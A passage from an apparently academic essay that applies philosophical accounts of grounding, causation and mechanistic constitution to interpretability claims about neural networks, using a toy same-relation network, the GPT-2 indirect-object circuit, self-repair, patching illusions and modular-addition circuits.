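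The objection would also count against Wilson's own relations. If certain parts compose a baseball, we can't work out by logic alone whether the baseball is anything more than the parts, or whether it has causal powers. Kortabarria makes the same point about a desk, and adds that metaphysicians don't give up on parthood for that reason. They settle such questions by further theorising.

This is a good defence of grounding as a subject for research, but it is less help to a researcher who wants to publish a grounding claim now. Anyone who learns that a body is charged can use existing physics to predict how it will move in a field. There is no comparable theory for predicting from "F grounds honesty" what the model will do when F is ablated, and deRosset allows that a theory of grounding may never do nearly as well as electromagnetism. For someone describing an experiment, revolutionary reductionism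 would be enough to justify a change of wording. There is no reason to write "grounds" if "F causes" or "F is part of" conveys more on the same evidence.

### What bare claims exclude

Schaffer objects that Wilson underrates bare grounding claims. The claim that an act is wrong in virtue of the pain it causes rules out the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them, even though it doesn't explain how pain makes acts wrong. Similarly, the bare causal claim that smoking causes cancer was worth knowing before anyone knew how.

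Philosophers normally also hold that a full ground necessitates what it grounds, so a grounding claim is open to counterexamples. deRosset considers the utilitarian claim that Oswald's assassination of Kennedy was wrong in virtue of failing to maximise utility. Critics look for acts that fail to maximise utility without being wrong, such as refusing to frame an innocent person to stop a crime wave. A utilitarian must either dispute such an example or change the theory. However, a plain claim that a feature determines a model's refusals is already open to counterexamples of this kind.

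It is less clear that a claim about one feature excludes a claim about another. Pain and divine command are rivals if each is supposed to be the complete explanation. But in a network, h4 and g2 can both ground the same answer, because one feeds the other. An answer can therefore have many grounds in different layers, and merely saying that one feature is a ground doesn't exclude any of the others.

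The comparison with causation is also closer in some cases than in others. We expect that preventing a cause will usually prevent its effect. deRosset discusses a contrast that Jason Turner draws between two standard examples of grounding. Without Socrates, there would be no set with Socrates as its only member. But if it is sunny, and therefore sunny or cloudy, it might well have been cloudy otherwise, and then it would still have been sunny or cloudy. Turner uses such differences to ask whether grounding is one thing. deRosset's answer is that counterfactual dependence simply varies independently of grounding, as being about the Pope does. This protects the unity of grounding at some cost to its informativeness, because it means that "F grounds the refusal" doesn't tell a researcher whether the model would still refuse without F. (Causes can have back-ups too, but a causal claim at least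 directs attention to what happens when the cause is absent.)

Bare "in virtue of" claims are more useful as general theses. Sider, in *Wilson against ground*, points out that physicalism says everything holds in virtue of physical facts without specifying how. Physicalists disagree about whether the link between mind and brain is identity or realisation, and need some way to state what they agree on. Sider thinks such general doctrines matter for what we can know, even if they are in a sense metaphysically superficial. Berker argues similarly that none of Wilson's specific relations captures what consequentialists mean when they say that acts are right because of the good they bring about.

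One thesis of this kind in interpretability is that a language model does everything it does in virtue of the elements in some SAE's dictionary. This covers thousands of behaviours that may depend on the dictionary in different ways, so no specific relation could replace "in virtue of". The thesis is also far from trivial, because an SAE reconstructs a layer's activations imperfectly, and the thesis would be false if some behaviour depended on what the reconstruction leaves out. But someone who has studied only F and honesty doesn't need such a general relation.

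### One relation or many

Berker argues, against Wilson, that grounding is a single relation. One argument is that different kinds of grounding form chains. The parts of Socrates' body ground Socrates, and Socrates grounds the set that contains only him. It seems to follow that his body parts ground the set, although they are neither parts nor members of it. Unrelated relations do not form chains like this. Dallas is larger than New York in area, and New York is larger than Los Angeles in population, but it doesn't follow that Dallas is larger than Los Angeles in any sense. Berker also observes that the specific relations never seem to run in opposite directions between the same two things, at least when one of them is not fundamental. If the relations had nothing in common, this would be a strange coincidence.

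Chains that mix causal and grounding links occur throughout a neural network. With x3 at 0, setting x4 to 1 causes h4 to be active, and h4's activity grounds the fact that h3 or h4 is active. But such examples may support a stronger conclusion than Berker wants. deRosset notes that if painting a table makes it black, and its being black makes it black or blue, then the painting made it black or blue. By the same reasoning, causation and grounding would be one relation, which most theorists of grounding deny. Berker leaves open whether they are. Schaffer has tried to establish the unity of grounding differently, by modelling it with the structural equations that researchers use for causation. In *Where grounding and causation part ways*, Koslicki (2015) raises several concerns about this approach.

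A claim can invoke a single, unified relation and still be uninformative. Descent is a single relation, but someone who learns that Ann is descended from Beth doesn't learn how many generations separate them or who came in between. Kortabarria treats Wilson's specific relations as species of one genus. On this view, functional realisation is grounding plus the filling of a role, and material constitution is grounding plus being in the same place at the same time. That may be right, but the answers Wilson asks for would all come from what is added to grounding. Kortabarria agrees with her that metaphysicians cannot get by on bare grounding claims, and defends the general notion mainly for what it reveals about the direction of dependence.

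It is harder than Wilson suggests to say which of two things is prior using only her materials. Cameron (2016), in *Do We Need Grounding?*, argues that they are inadequate for describing how some parts of reality give rise to others. One difficulty is that we may want to rank two things when neither is fundamental. In a neural network, the order of computation gives a ranking between layers but not within a layer. One researcher may think that the direction h3 + h4 is the real unit and that the two neurons matter only as its components. Another may think that the neurons are basic and the direction is just a way of adding them up. They could agree about every activation and every intervention, and still use the general vocabulary of grounding to state what they disagree about.

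### Explanations and mechanisms behind the claim

If bare grounding claims are not very informative, one response is to derive them from something more informative. In *Scientific Explanation as a Guide to Ground*, Kortabarria and Giannotti propose starting from explanations that scientists already accept. When a good scientific explanation shows what makes something the case without citing a cause, they take that as a reason to think that the explaining facts ground the fact explained. Their first example is Königsberg, where seven bridges connected two islands with the land around them, and nobody could cross every bridge exactly once on a single walk. Euler proved that such a walk is possible only if zero or two land masses have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four did, so on this proposal the layout grounds the impossibility of the walk.

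Kortabarria and Giannotti also answer the complaint that grounding is too vague for science. They argue that causation is just as generic, since it covers colliding particles, collapsing cryptocurrencies and firing neurons, yet scientists don't reject it. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to ban the word. But the Königsberg example is enlightening because of Euler's condition on odd numbers. Someone who heard only that the layout grounds the impossibility could not tell whether an eighth bridge would help. It would, since joining any two land masses leaves just two with an odd number. The inference also runs from an explanation to a grounding claim, so an interpretability researcher who has worked out how features produce a behaviour may call the behaviour grounded in them, but cannot start with the grounding claim and treat it as the explanation.

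Trogdon concentrates on what connects a ground to what it grounds. A cut diamond is hard partly in virtue of how its carbon atoms are bonded and arranged. We understand this connection once we learn that the atoms compose the diamond and that their causal powers together make up the powers in which its hardness consists. Trogdon calls a relation of this kind, or a chain of them, a grounding mechanism. The gene example needs a chain of two, because the properties of the nucleotides realise the property of being DNA, which in turn realises the property of being a gene. Some grounding may have no mechanism. The fact that one thing is red and another is round holds in virtue of the two facts it combines, and there seems to be nothing further to explain about how it does.

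Naming a genuine connection does not always explain a grounding claim, as Trogdon recognises. Suppose that Socrates exists. His existence then grounds the fact that either he exists or the set containing only him has some property that it actually lacks. Socrates is connected to the set as its member, but his membership has nothing to do with why the fact holds. Trogdon therefore requires the connection to match the form of the grounding claim it is supposed to explain. The same-relation network shows why interpretability needs a similar restriction. On (1, 1, 0, 1), h4 feeds both g2 and g4. A diagram that traced h4 to the output through g4 would contain only real connections, but it would not explain the answer "no", because that path pushes towards "yes".

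Trogdon's account supplies the kind of relation that Wilson said was missing, and so shows how a grounding claim can become informative. Trogdon and Wilson disagree about whether a general relation exists, but they would give authors much the same advice about what to add to "grounded in F".

### A bare claim about one feature

Suppose that researchers find a feature whose activation is high when a model answers honestly and low when it does not. Several hypotheses would fit this finding. The feature might be a by-product that shares a source with whatever makes the model honest, as g3 and g4 share a source with g1 and g2. Or it might come late in the computation and record an answer that earlier layers have already settled. If the researchers claim that the model's honesty is literally grounded in the feature, they rule out both hypotheses. A determination claim would not rule out both,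 so the grounding claim adds useful information while these hypotheses are still open.

The claim leaves open whether a second feature would keep the model honest if researchers ablated the first, whether the feature is one of many in a long chain, and whether it works only for certain kinds of questions. It also doesn't imply that raising the feature would make the model more honest. On (1, 1, 0, 1), the network answers "no" in virtue of h4's being active. On (1, 0, 0, 0), it also answers "no", but because of h1, and setting h4 to 1 there changes the answer to "yes".

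The researchers have to intervene on the feature to exclude the by-product hypothesis. If the model's answers then change, they have evidence that the feature causes the honest answers. They would do better to make this causal claim, because it excludes the same two hypotheses and also predicts what an intervention will do.

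## Causation: features whose change would change the behaviour

On the philosopher James Woodward's account, a cause is something one could manipulate to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer. A drop in air pressure moves the dial and brings a storm, so the dial predicts the storm. But moving the dial by hand does not bring a storm, so the dial does not cause one.

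To test whether X causes Y, Woodward requires an intervention on X to take full control of X, to affect Y only through X, and to be independent of Y's other causes. A drug trial can break the second condition, because taking any pill helps some patients recover and a useless drug can therefore seem to work. An experimenter who sets a barometer's dial to match the air pressure breaks the third, and the dial will still predict the storm without causing it. Researchers can meet these conditions more easily in a neural network than in most laboratories, because they can overwrite a single activation directly.

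Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, apply the account to language models. They define X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. This condition is easy to meet because one such intervention is enough. In the same-relation network, even g3 counts as a cause of the answer, because setting it to 1 sometimes changes the answer, although setting it to 0 never does. A causal claim is more informative if it specifies which change to the feature changes the behaviour, on which inputs and by how much.

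### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, which Joshi and colleagues illustrate with refusal. A question about association is whether certain activations are correlated with refusing. Researchers can use such a correlation to predict refusals even if the activations don't cause them. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Good enough equipment could recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

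A question about intervention is whether the model would refuse more or less often if researchers set those activations themselves. A counterfactual question concerns a single case. For example, if a user tricked the model into answering a harmful prompt, would it have refused had the activations been different? Evidence at one level does not in general settle questions at the next.

A feature can also cause behaviour without being associated with it. In the same-relation network, whether the first pair matches has zero correlation with the answer. Yet setting h1 and h2 to 0 changes the answer on all eight inputs whose first pair differs. The correlation is zero because a mismatch in the first pair leads to "no" when the second pair matches and to "yes" when it doesn't.

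Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a change specified in numbers, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same input, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. On (1, 0, 0, 1), the network answers "yes", and rerunning it with h1 set to 0 shows that it would have answered "no". Changes described in words are harder to test. To find out what a model would have done if it had regarded a request as harmful, researchers would need to know which activations that involves.

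### What an average effect can hide

The effect of setting features F to the value f instead of f′ is a difference between two expected outputs:

E[y | do(F = f)] − E[y | do(F = f′)]

Here E is the average over the inputs D, and "do" is Pearl's notation for setting a value by intervention rather than observing it. In an ablation study, the second term is usually the average for the unmodified network. The result depends on the replacement value, as we see when we replace h1 and h2 in the same-relation network in different ways.

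| Replacement for h1 and h2 | Average y | "Yes" answers | Where the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.49 | 8 | |
| 0 and 0 | 0.005 | 8 | The 8 inputs whose first pair differs |
| Their averages, 0.25 and 0.25 | −0.49 | 8 | The 8 inputs whose first pair matches |
| Their values on a randomly chosen input | −0.49 on average | 8 on average | Any input, half of the time |

Each ablation changes half the answers, but the number of "yes" answers stays the same because the changes in the two directions cancel out. Replacing h1 and h2 with their averages doesn't even change the average of y. Researchers who used zeros would conclude that the two neurons matter when the first pair differs, while researchers who used averages would conclude that they matter when it matches. Both would be right about their own intervention. (The averages act like a mismatch because the output rule treats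 0.5, their sum, much as it treats 1.)

The effect also depends on the inputs. With h2 at 0, lowering h1 from 1 to 0 raises y by 1.99 if the second pair differs and lowers it by 0.01 if the second pair matches. The average over all sixteen inputs is a rise of 0.99, which describes neither case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, when causes combine non-linearly, a causal effect is well defined only relative to background conditions.

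### Necessity, sufficiency and size

A feature is necessary for a behaviour on a given input if removing the feature stops the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour. Neuron h4 is necessary for the answer "no" on only two of the eight inputs that get this answer, (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1), because a different neuron detects the mismatch on the others. It isn't sufficient in general either, because setting it to 1 gives "no" on the eight inputs whose first pair matches but "yes" on the rest.

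A feature can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, and vice versa. If either of two identical circuits can produce a behaviour on its own, each is sufficient but not necessary, so removing just one doesn't change the behaviour. If a behaviour needs two signals at once, each signal is necessary but not sufficient.

The size of a neuron's effect on y does not determine whether the answer changes. On (1, 1, 0, 1), h4's effects through g2 and g4 nearly cancel, so removing h4 changes y by only 0.01, which is enough to change the answer. On (1, 0, 0, 0), removing g3 raises y by 0.99, but the answer stays the same. Ranking neurons by how far they move the output would not match ranking them by how often they change the answer.

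### A circuit for indirect objects

One of the most studied causal claims about a language model concerns GPT-2 Small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigated how the model completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. The task is called indirect object identification, because the missing word names the person who receives something. A model could do it by simply finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over.

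Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the score the model gives the right name minus the score it gives the repeated name, before it turns scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The right name had the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences.

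The researchers removed an attention head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed any sign of which name was repeated. Setting outputs to 0 had given noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the usual average.

They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. Three "name mover" heads near the end attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Four earlier heads stop the name movers from attending to "John", using information from heads that detect the repetition. Two other heads make the right name less likely, possibly so that the model is less confident when it is wrong. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

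When Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside the circuit with their average outputs, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. This is evidence that the 26 heads are sufficient, but only in combination with the model's MLP layers, the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. The researchers left the MLP layers in place when they tested the circuit, and when they separately removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

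In the test of necessity, removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads began copying the name. Wang and colleagues added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit.

A circuit can therefore score well on its own and still be missing components. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the two heads that work against the correct answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. So Wang and colleagues used a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still matched. The two matched when the heads were chosen at random or removed as whole groups. But the circuit failed the most demanding version of the test, a search for the worst combination of heads, which found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit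 difference.

The circuit did lead to a successful prediction about new inputs. If the model finds the right name by detecting that the other one is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also found that some heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account did not cover.

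### When the rest of the model compensates

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They measured an attention head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next word. They compared this with how much the score falls when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. The two would be equal if no later part of the model responded to the change. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call self-repair.

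Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the score rose after the researchers removed a helpful head. They also report that the backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text when nothing has been removed. So "backup" describes what these heads do on Wang and colleagues' sentences rather than a permanent function.

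Self-repair can also happen without a backup. Before computing its scores, a language model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges what remains. By a rough estimate, this alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. Self-repair also comes from neurons that normally cancel part of what the head contributes. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, because the neuron's subtraction disappears too.

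A small ablation effect can therefore mean that a head does very little, or that it does a lot and something else compensates. Rushing and Nanda say that the "true effect" of such a head becomes unclear. It may be better to distinguish two effects. The direct effect is what the head contributes with everything else held fixed, as in Millière and Buckner's definition of a direct cause. The total effect is what the model would lose without the head, after the rest has adjusted. An author who writes that a head "matters" should specify which effect they mean.

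Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable for finding circuits, where the aim is to decide which heads belong, not to measure each one exactly. A few heads are usually so much more important than the rest that even a large underestimate wouldn't exclude them, though it could exclude borderline heads. Rushing and Nanda are more worried that ablation puts a model into states that no input would produce, in which it may behave erratically. Setting outputs to 0 is particularly risky because it can greatly change the size of the running total.

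### Patching along a misleading direction

Patching a single direction in a layer can also mislead by creating an effect that the direction doesn't normally have. In the same-relation network, later neurons use only the sum h1 + h2. The difference h1 − h2 records which object in a mismatched first pair is the 1, but it doesn't affect the answer. For example, the network answers "no" to both (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), which differ only in this way.

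Now suppose a researcher patches from the second input to the first along the direction (½, −½, ½, ½). The strength of this direction is −½ on the first input and ½ on the second, so the patch adds the whole direction once. This changes the first layer's activations from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (½, ½, ½, ½). Both pairs now register as mismatched, and the answer changes to "yes". The answer changes because the patch switches on h3 and h4, which are off for both inputs. The size of the patch comes from a difference between the inputs that the network ignores, so it would be wrong to conclude that the network uses the order of the objects to reach its answer.

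Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The illusory direction combines a disconnected direction, which varies between inputs but has no effect, with a dormant one, which could have an effect but doesn't normally vary. They looked for the illusion in the indirect-object task by training a search method to find the single direction that best transfers which of the two names comes first. They searched in the MLP layer of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the running total after that layer. The table shows how much patching reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

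| What they patched | MLP layer | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the running total, all three patches have similar effects, as one would expect if the model uses that direction. (Here, "disconnected" means ignored by the three name movers.) In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part that can't affect anything by itself, and patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect is poor evidence about what the layer learned.

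Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the finding as a fact about how networks spread information across neurons, and point out that a good direction can also have a disconnected part. For example, half of the direction of neuron h1 lies along h1 + h2 and the other half along h1 − h2, which has no effect on the later neurons. This is a good reason not to dismiss a direction merely for having a disconnected part.

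Wu and colleagues' worked example is less convincing. It uses Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value carries the signal. Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of its direction, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patch along what remains from the x = 5 run into the x = 1 run. The output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject even this direction. But they left the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Restoring its length, as Makelov and colleagues do, makes the hidden values (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger. The restored test also accepts the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output, so the toy example supports neither side.

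Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the direction in the MLP layer changed which name the model preferred only 4.2% of the time, while patching the direction in the running total changed it 74.8% of the time. They take 4% to mean that the search found nothing. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the model's preference has barely changed. For example, it halves when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, if the other name has the remaining probability. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a task. A component therefore matters if patching it reliably removes half of the model's preference, because patching a few such components together would reverse that preference.

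Both sides accept that the patch affects the output, but they disagree about whether this reveals anything about the unpatched model. The layer might contain two signals about the names that cancel out until patching separates them. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they find it unlikely, partly because, by the same reasoning, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would contain cancelling signals. Their advice to search in the running total where possible, and to check any direction with further tests, seems sound on either view.

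### Role, uniqueness and reach

Unlike a determination claim, a causal claim has a direction. The answer and d2 together determine d1, but changing the network's output can't change h1 or h2, because the network computes them earlier. A researcher can also use a causal claim to predict what will happen when a feature changes, whereas a bare grounding claim leaves open whether the behaviour would survive without the feature. Even a successful intervention leaves several important questions unanswered.

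Even when changing a feature changes the model's behaviour, the feature's normal role may be unclear. Researchers can change a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome by editing a single MLP layer, and earlier work found that this succeeds even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that such edits closely resemble patches that activate a dormant direction. A successful edit therefore shows that changing the layer can change the answer, but not that the model normally retrieves the fact from that layer. Steering has the same problem, especially when it pushes activations further than the model does on its own.

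An effect also doesn't show that the feature is the only cause, or the main one. Joshi and colleagues write that an intervention can show that changing a layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is "*the* refusal mechanism". In GPT-2 Small, either the name mover heads or their backups can do most of the copying. Wu and colleagues could not transfer the order of the names by patching any single head in layer 8, but patching the whole attention layer worked about half the time. According to Lin and Liu, patching studies rely on assumptions that are seldom stated, including that there are no dormant parallel routes.

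The effect may also fail to extend beyond the inputs researchers tested. Joshi and colleagues (2026) cite two results from 2024 as examples of this recurring problem. In one, a direction predicted a property accurately, but steering along it did not reliably change behaviour. In the other, ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test inputs, but the circuit proved brittle when the inputs changed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. A researcher can check an intervention on all sixteen inputs to the same-relation network. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so a general claim about what a feature does needs some reason to expect the same effect on untested prompts.

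## Constitution: features as working parts of a mechanism

In the same-relation network, changing the input x4 always changes the answer, and changing the neuron h4 sometimes does. Both are causes of the answer, but only h4 is part of how the network reaches it. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish etiological explanations, which cite the earlier causes of a behaviour, from constitutive explanations, which describe the mechanism that carries it out. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* discusses a mouse that finds a platform hidden in a pool of cloudy water. The mouse's earlier swims may help cause its success, but the spatial maps its hippocampus generates are part of the navigating itself.

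*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) defines a mechanism as a collection of entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. A part is constitutively relevant to the phenomenon if it belongs to that collection. A roundworm has a mechanism for backing away when something touches its head, but there is no mechanism of the worm as a whole. Likewise, a feature can be part of a language model without being part of its mechanism for refusing requests, so a claim about constitution has to specify the behaviour.

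### Mutual manipulability

Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* proposes a test for working parts called mutual manipulability. He bases it on what neuroscientists do: they damage or stimulate part of a brain and watch the animal, and they give the animal a task and record from the part. A part passes if some change to its activity changes what the whole does, and some change to what the whole does changes the part's activity. If neither is true, the part is irrelevant. Interpretability researchers run both kinds of experiment when they ablate or patch a feature and when they record its activation during a task.

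All four first-layer neurons pass. For example, the input (1, 1, 0, 1) activates h4, and ablating h4 then changes the answer. The other three pass in the same way on other inputs. The input x4 fails because it is not part of the network's processing. Recording it during the task would also be pointless, since the researcher chose its value. Similarly, an insulting prompt might cause a language model to refuse without being part of its mechanism for refusing.

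More surprisingly, g3 also passes, even though ablating it never changes an answer. Some inputs activate it, and setting it to 1 sometimes changes an answer, which is all the test requires.

### Whether anyone can intervene on a whole

Craver defined "change" in terms of Woodward's interventions. Such an intervention on one thing may affect another only through the first. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016) and Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini (2017) objected that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to see what happens to its parts. A whole can't change unless some of its parts do, so anything that changes the whole also changes a part directly. For example, replacing the input (1, 1, 1, 1) with (1, 1, 0, 1) changes the network's computation and activates h4. But the activity of h4 is part of the new computation, so it can't also be an effect of it. The philosopher David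 Lewis similarly pointed out that saying a whole sentence doesn't cause you to say its first half.

Krickel presents the result as a dilemma. If changing the whole counts as an intervention, then Woodward's theory implies that the whole causes its parts, which makes constitution a kind of causation. If it doesn't count, nothing can pass the second half of the test. For interpretability, this means that recording a feature during a task shows that the prompt affects the feature, but not how the task as a whole affects it.

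### Constitution as lying between input and output

Craver and his co-authors replied in 2021 by giving up interventions on wholes. Someone who "engages the whole" really sets its starting conditions, for example by tapping the worm's head. The tap starts a chain of events that runs through certain neurons and ends with the worm moving backwards. Being constitutively relevant means lying causally between the tap and the movement. Their new test, called matched interlevel experiments, has four requirements, and h4 meets them all for the answer "no".

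| Requirement | How h4 meets it |
|---|---|
| Blocking the part while supplying the input changes the outcome | On (1, 1, 0, 1), setting h4 to 0 changes "no" to "yes" |
| Stimulating the part produces the outcome | On (0, 0, 0, 0), setting h4 to 1 changes "yes" to "no" |
| The part is active when the input produces the outcome | On (1, 1, 0, 1), h4 is 1 and the answer is "no" |
| The part's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all the experiments | h4 is 1 both when stimulated and when active by itself |

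The last requirement matters most for steering, which can push a feature to values that no input produces. In a biological example, brushing a worm's head makes a touch neuron fire faster. Extreme firing can kill the neuron, but brushing never does. Patching largely avoids this problem because it copies values from other inputs.

Craver and colleagues say that passing the test is enough to establish constitution but not necessary. Removing one kidney may have no visible effect, because the other can still regulate the concentration of the blood, yet both kidneys normally regulate it. Similarly, when the input changes from (1, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 1), g2 falls from 1 to 0 and g3 rises from 0 to 1 in the second layer. The answer changes from "no" to "yes", and either neuron's change alone would have been enough to change it. A researcher who ablates a feature and sees no effect therefore can't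 conclude that the feature is not a working part.

### The 2025 rejoinder

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that this reply gives up what made the original test interesting. If the constituents are just the links between input and output, a constitutive explanation is a causal explanation with more steps. Changing the input doesn't change the phenomenon either, since the phenomenon is now the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. To change that, one would have to rewire the worm's brain or, in a neural network, alter the weights. (Krickel tries to avoid this outcome. On her account, parts cause and are affected by temporal stages of the whole activity, while constitution itself remains non-causal.)

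The new test also can't show that something is not part of a mechanism. In 2007 Craver used mutual manipulability to argue that the increased blood flow seen in brain scans is not part of the mechanism for mental tasks, because people could still do the tasks without it. But a part that fails the 2021 test might still belong to the mechanism, as the kidney does. This seems the more serious problem for interpretability. Most researchers have little reason to care whether constitution is a special kind of causation, but anyone who claims to have found all the parts of a circuit needs a way to rule other components out.

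Baumgartner and Casini also find the phrase "causally between" ambiguous. If it only means that the part is somewhere on a causal path, recording the part and either blocking or stimulating it would be enough, and the other requirements are unnecessary. If it means that the input's influence passes through the part, even all four requirements are too weak, because researchers might run the experiments under different background conditions. For example, a feature might respond to harmful requests only in long conversations and affect refusals only in short ones, where its level is unrelated to whether the request is harmful. It could pass every experiment without ever carrying information about harm to the refusal.

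The remedy is to keep the background fixed, block the other routes, and check whether changing the input still changes the output. This test also detects g3. If we hold g1, g2 and g4 at their values for (1, 1, 0, 1) and change x2 to 0, the answer still changes, and the change can only have come through g3. Researchers who want to claim that a feature is a working part should therefore record and patch on the same prompts, and replace activations along single routes where they can.

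The two sides also disagree about parts that don't change while the mechanism works. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Craver and colleagues count it as a component, although pedalling doesn't change it. Baumgartner and Casini reply that something the pedalling doesn't affect can't lie causally between the pedalling and the motion, and that if every such standing condition counted, gravity would be a component too. A network's weights are standing conditions, and so is an activation that hardly varies from input to input. Setting such an activation to 0 may wreck the behaviour, whereas replacing it with its average would do almost nothing. When the two ablations give such different results, the feature may be a standing condition, like the bracket.

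Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own No De-Coupling theory. It defines the constituents of a phenomenon as the members of a minimal set of its parts such that nothing can change the phenomenon without directly changing at least one of them. Both kidneys count as constituents, but the bracket does not. The first layer of the same-relation network could not be such a set for the whole computation, because patching g2 changes the computation without affecting h1 to h4. No single ablation can establish constitution in this sense. The evidence for it is a long search that fails to find a way to change the phenomenon without directly changing any member of the proposed set. Such a search would be a lot of work in a language model.

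### How a network adds on a circle

A mechanistic explanation normally covers what each part does and how the parts fit together, not just whether they lie between input and output. Some of the most detailed explanations of this kind are of small networks that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a small relative of a language model) to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but it got nearly all the other pairs right only after around 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

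The researchers found that the trained network places each number on several circles. On circle k, the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). According to their account, it then adds the angles of the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

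Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the circles. The score is highest when c is correct. The network mainly uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Using several makes it much less likely to confuse the right answer with a wrong one. On the k = 14 circle alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, hardly less than the correct answer's 1. Over all five, if they have equal weight, it scores about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

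Nanda and colleagues checked these steps against the network's weights and activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using the sines and cosines of a single circle explained over 85% of the variation in activity. Ten directions, two for each circle, accounted for nearly all of the connection from the neurons to the scores. When the researchers removed those ten directions, the loss (a measure of error) rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. When they kept only those directions, the loss fell by half. These ablations would have been enough to show that the five circles matter, but the researchers needed the rest of the work to explain what happens to the circles between input and output.

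### The same answers by a different route

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59, and compared one that had ordinary attention with one that had constant attention. Constant attention passes on the two inputs in fixed proportions, so it can't be used to multiply them. Both networks reached perfect accuracy, and both placed the numbers on circles. The researchers concluded that the first network uses what they call the Clock algorithm, which adds angles as Nanda and colleagues described, and that the second uses a different one, the Pizza algorithm.

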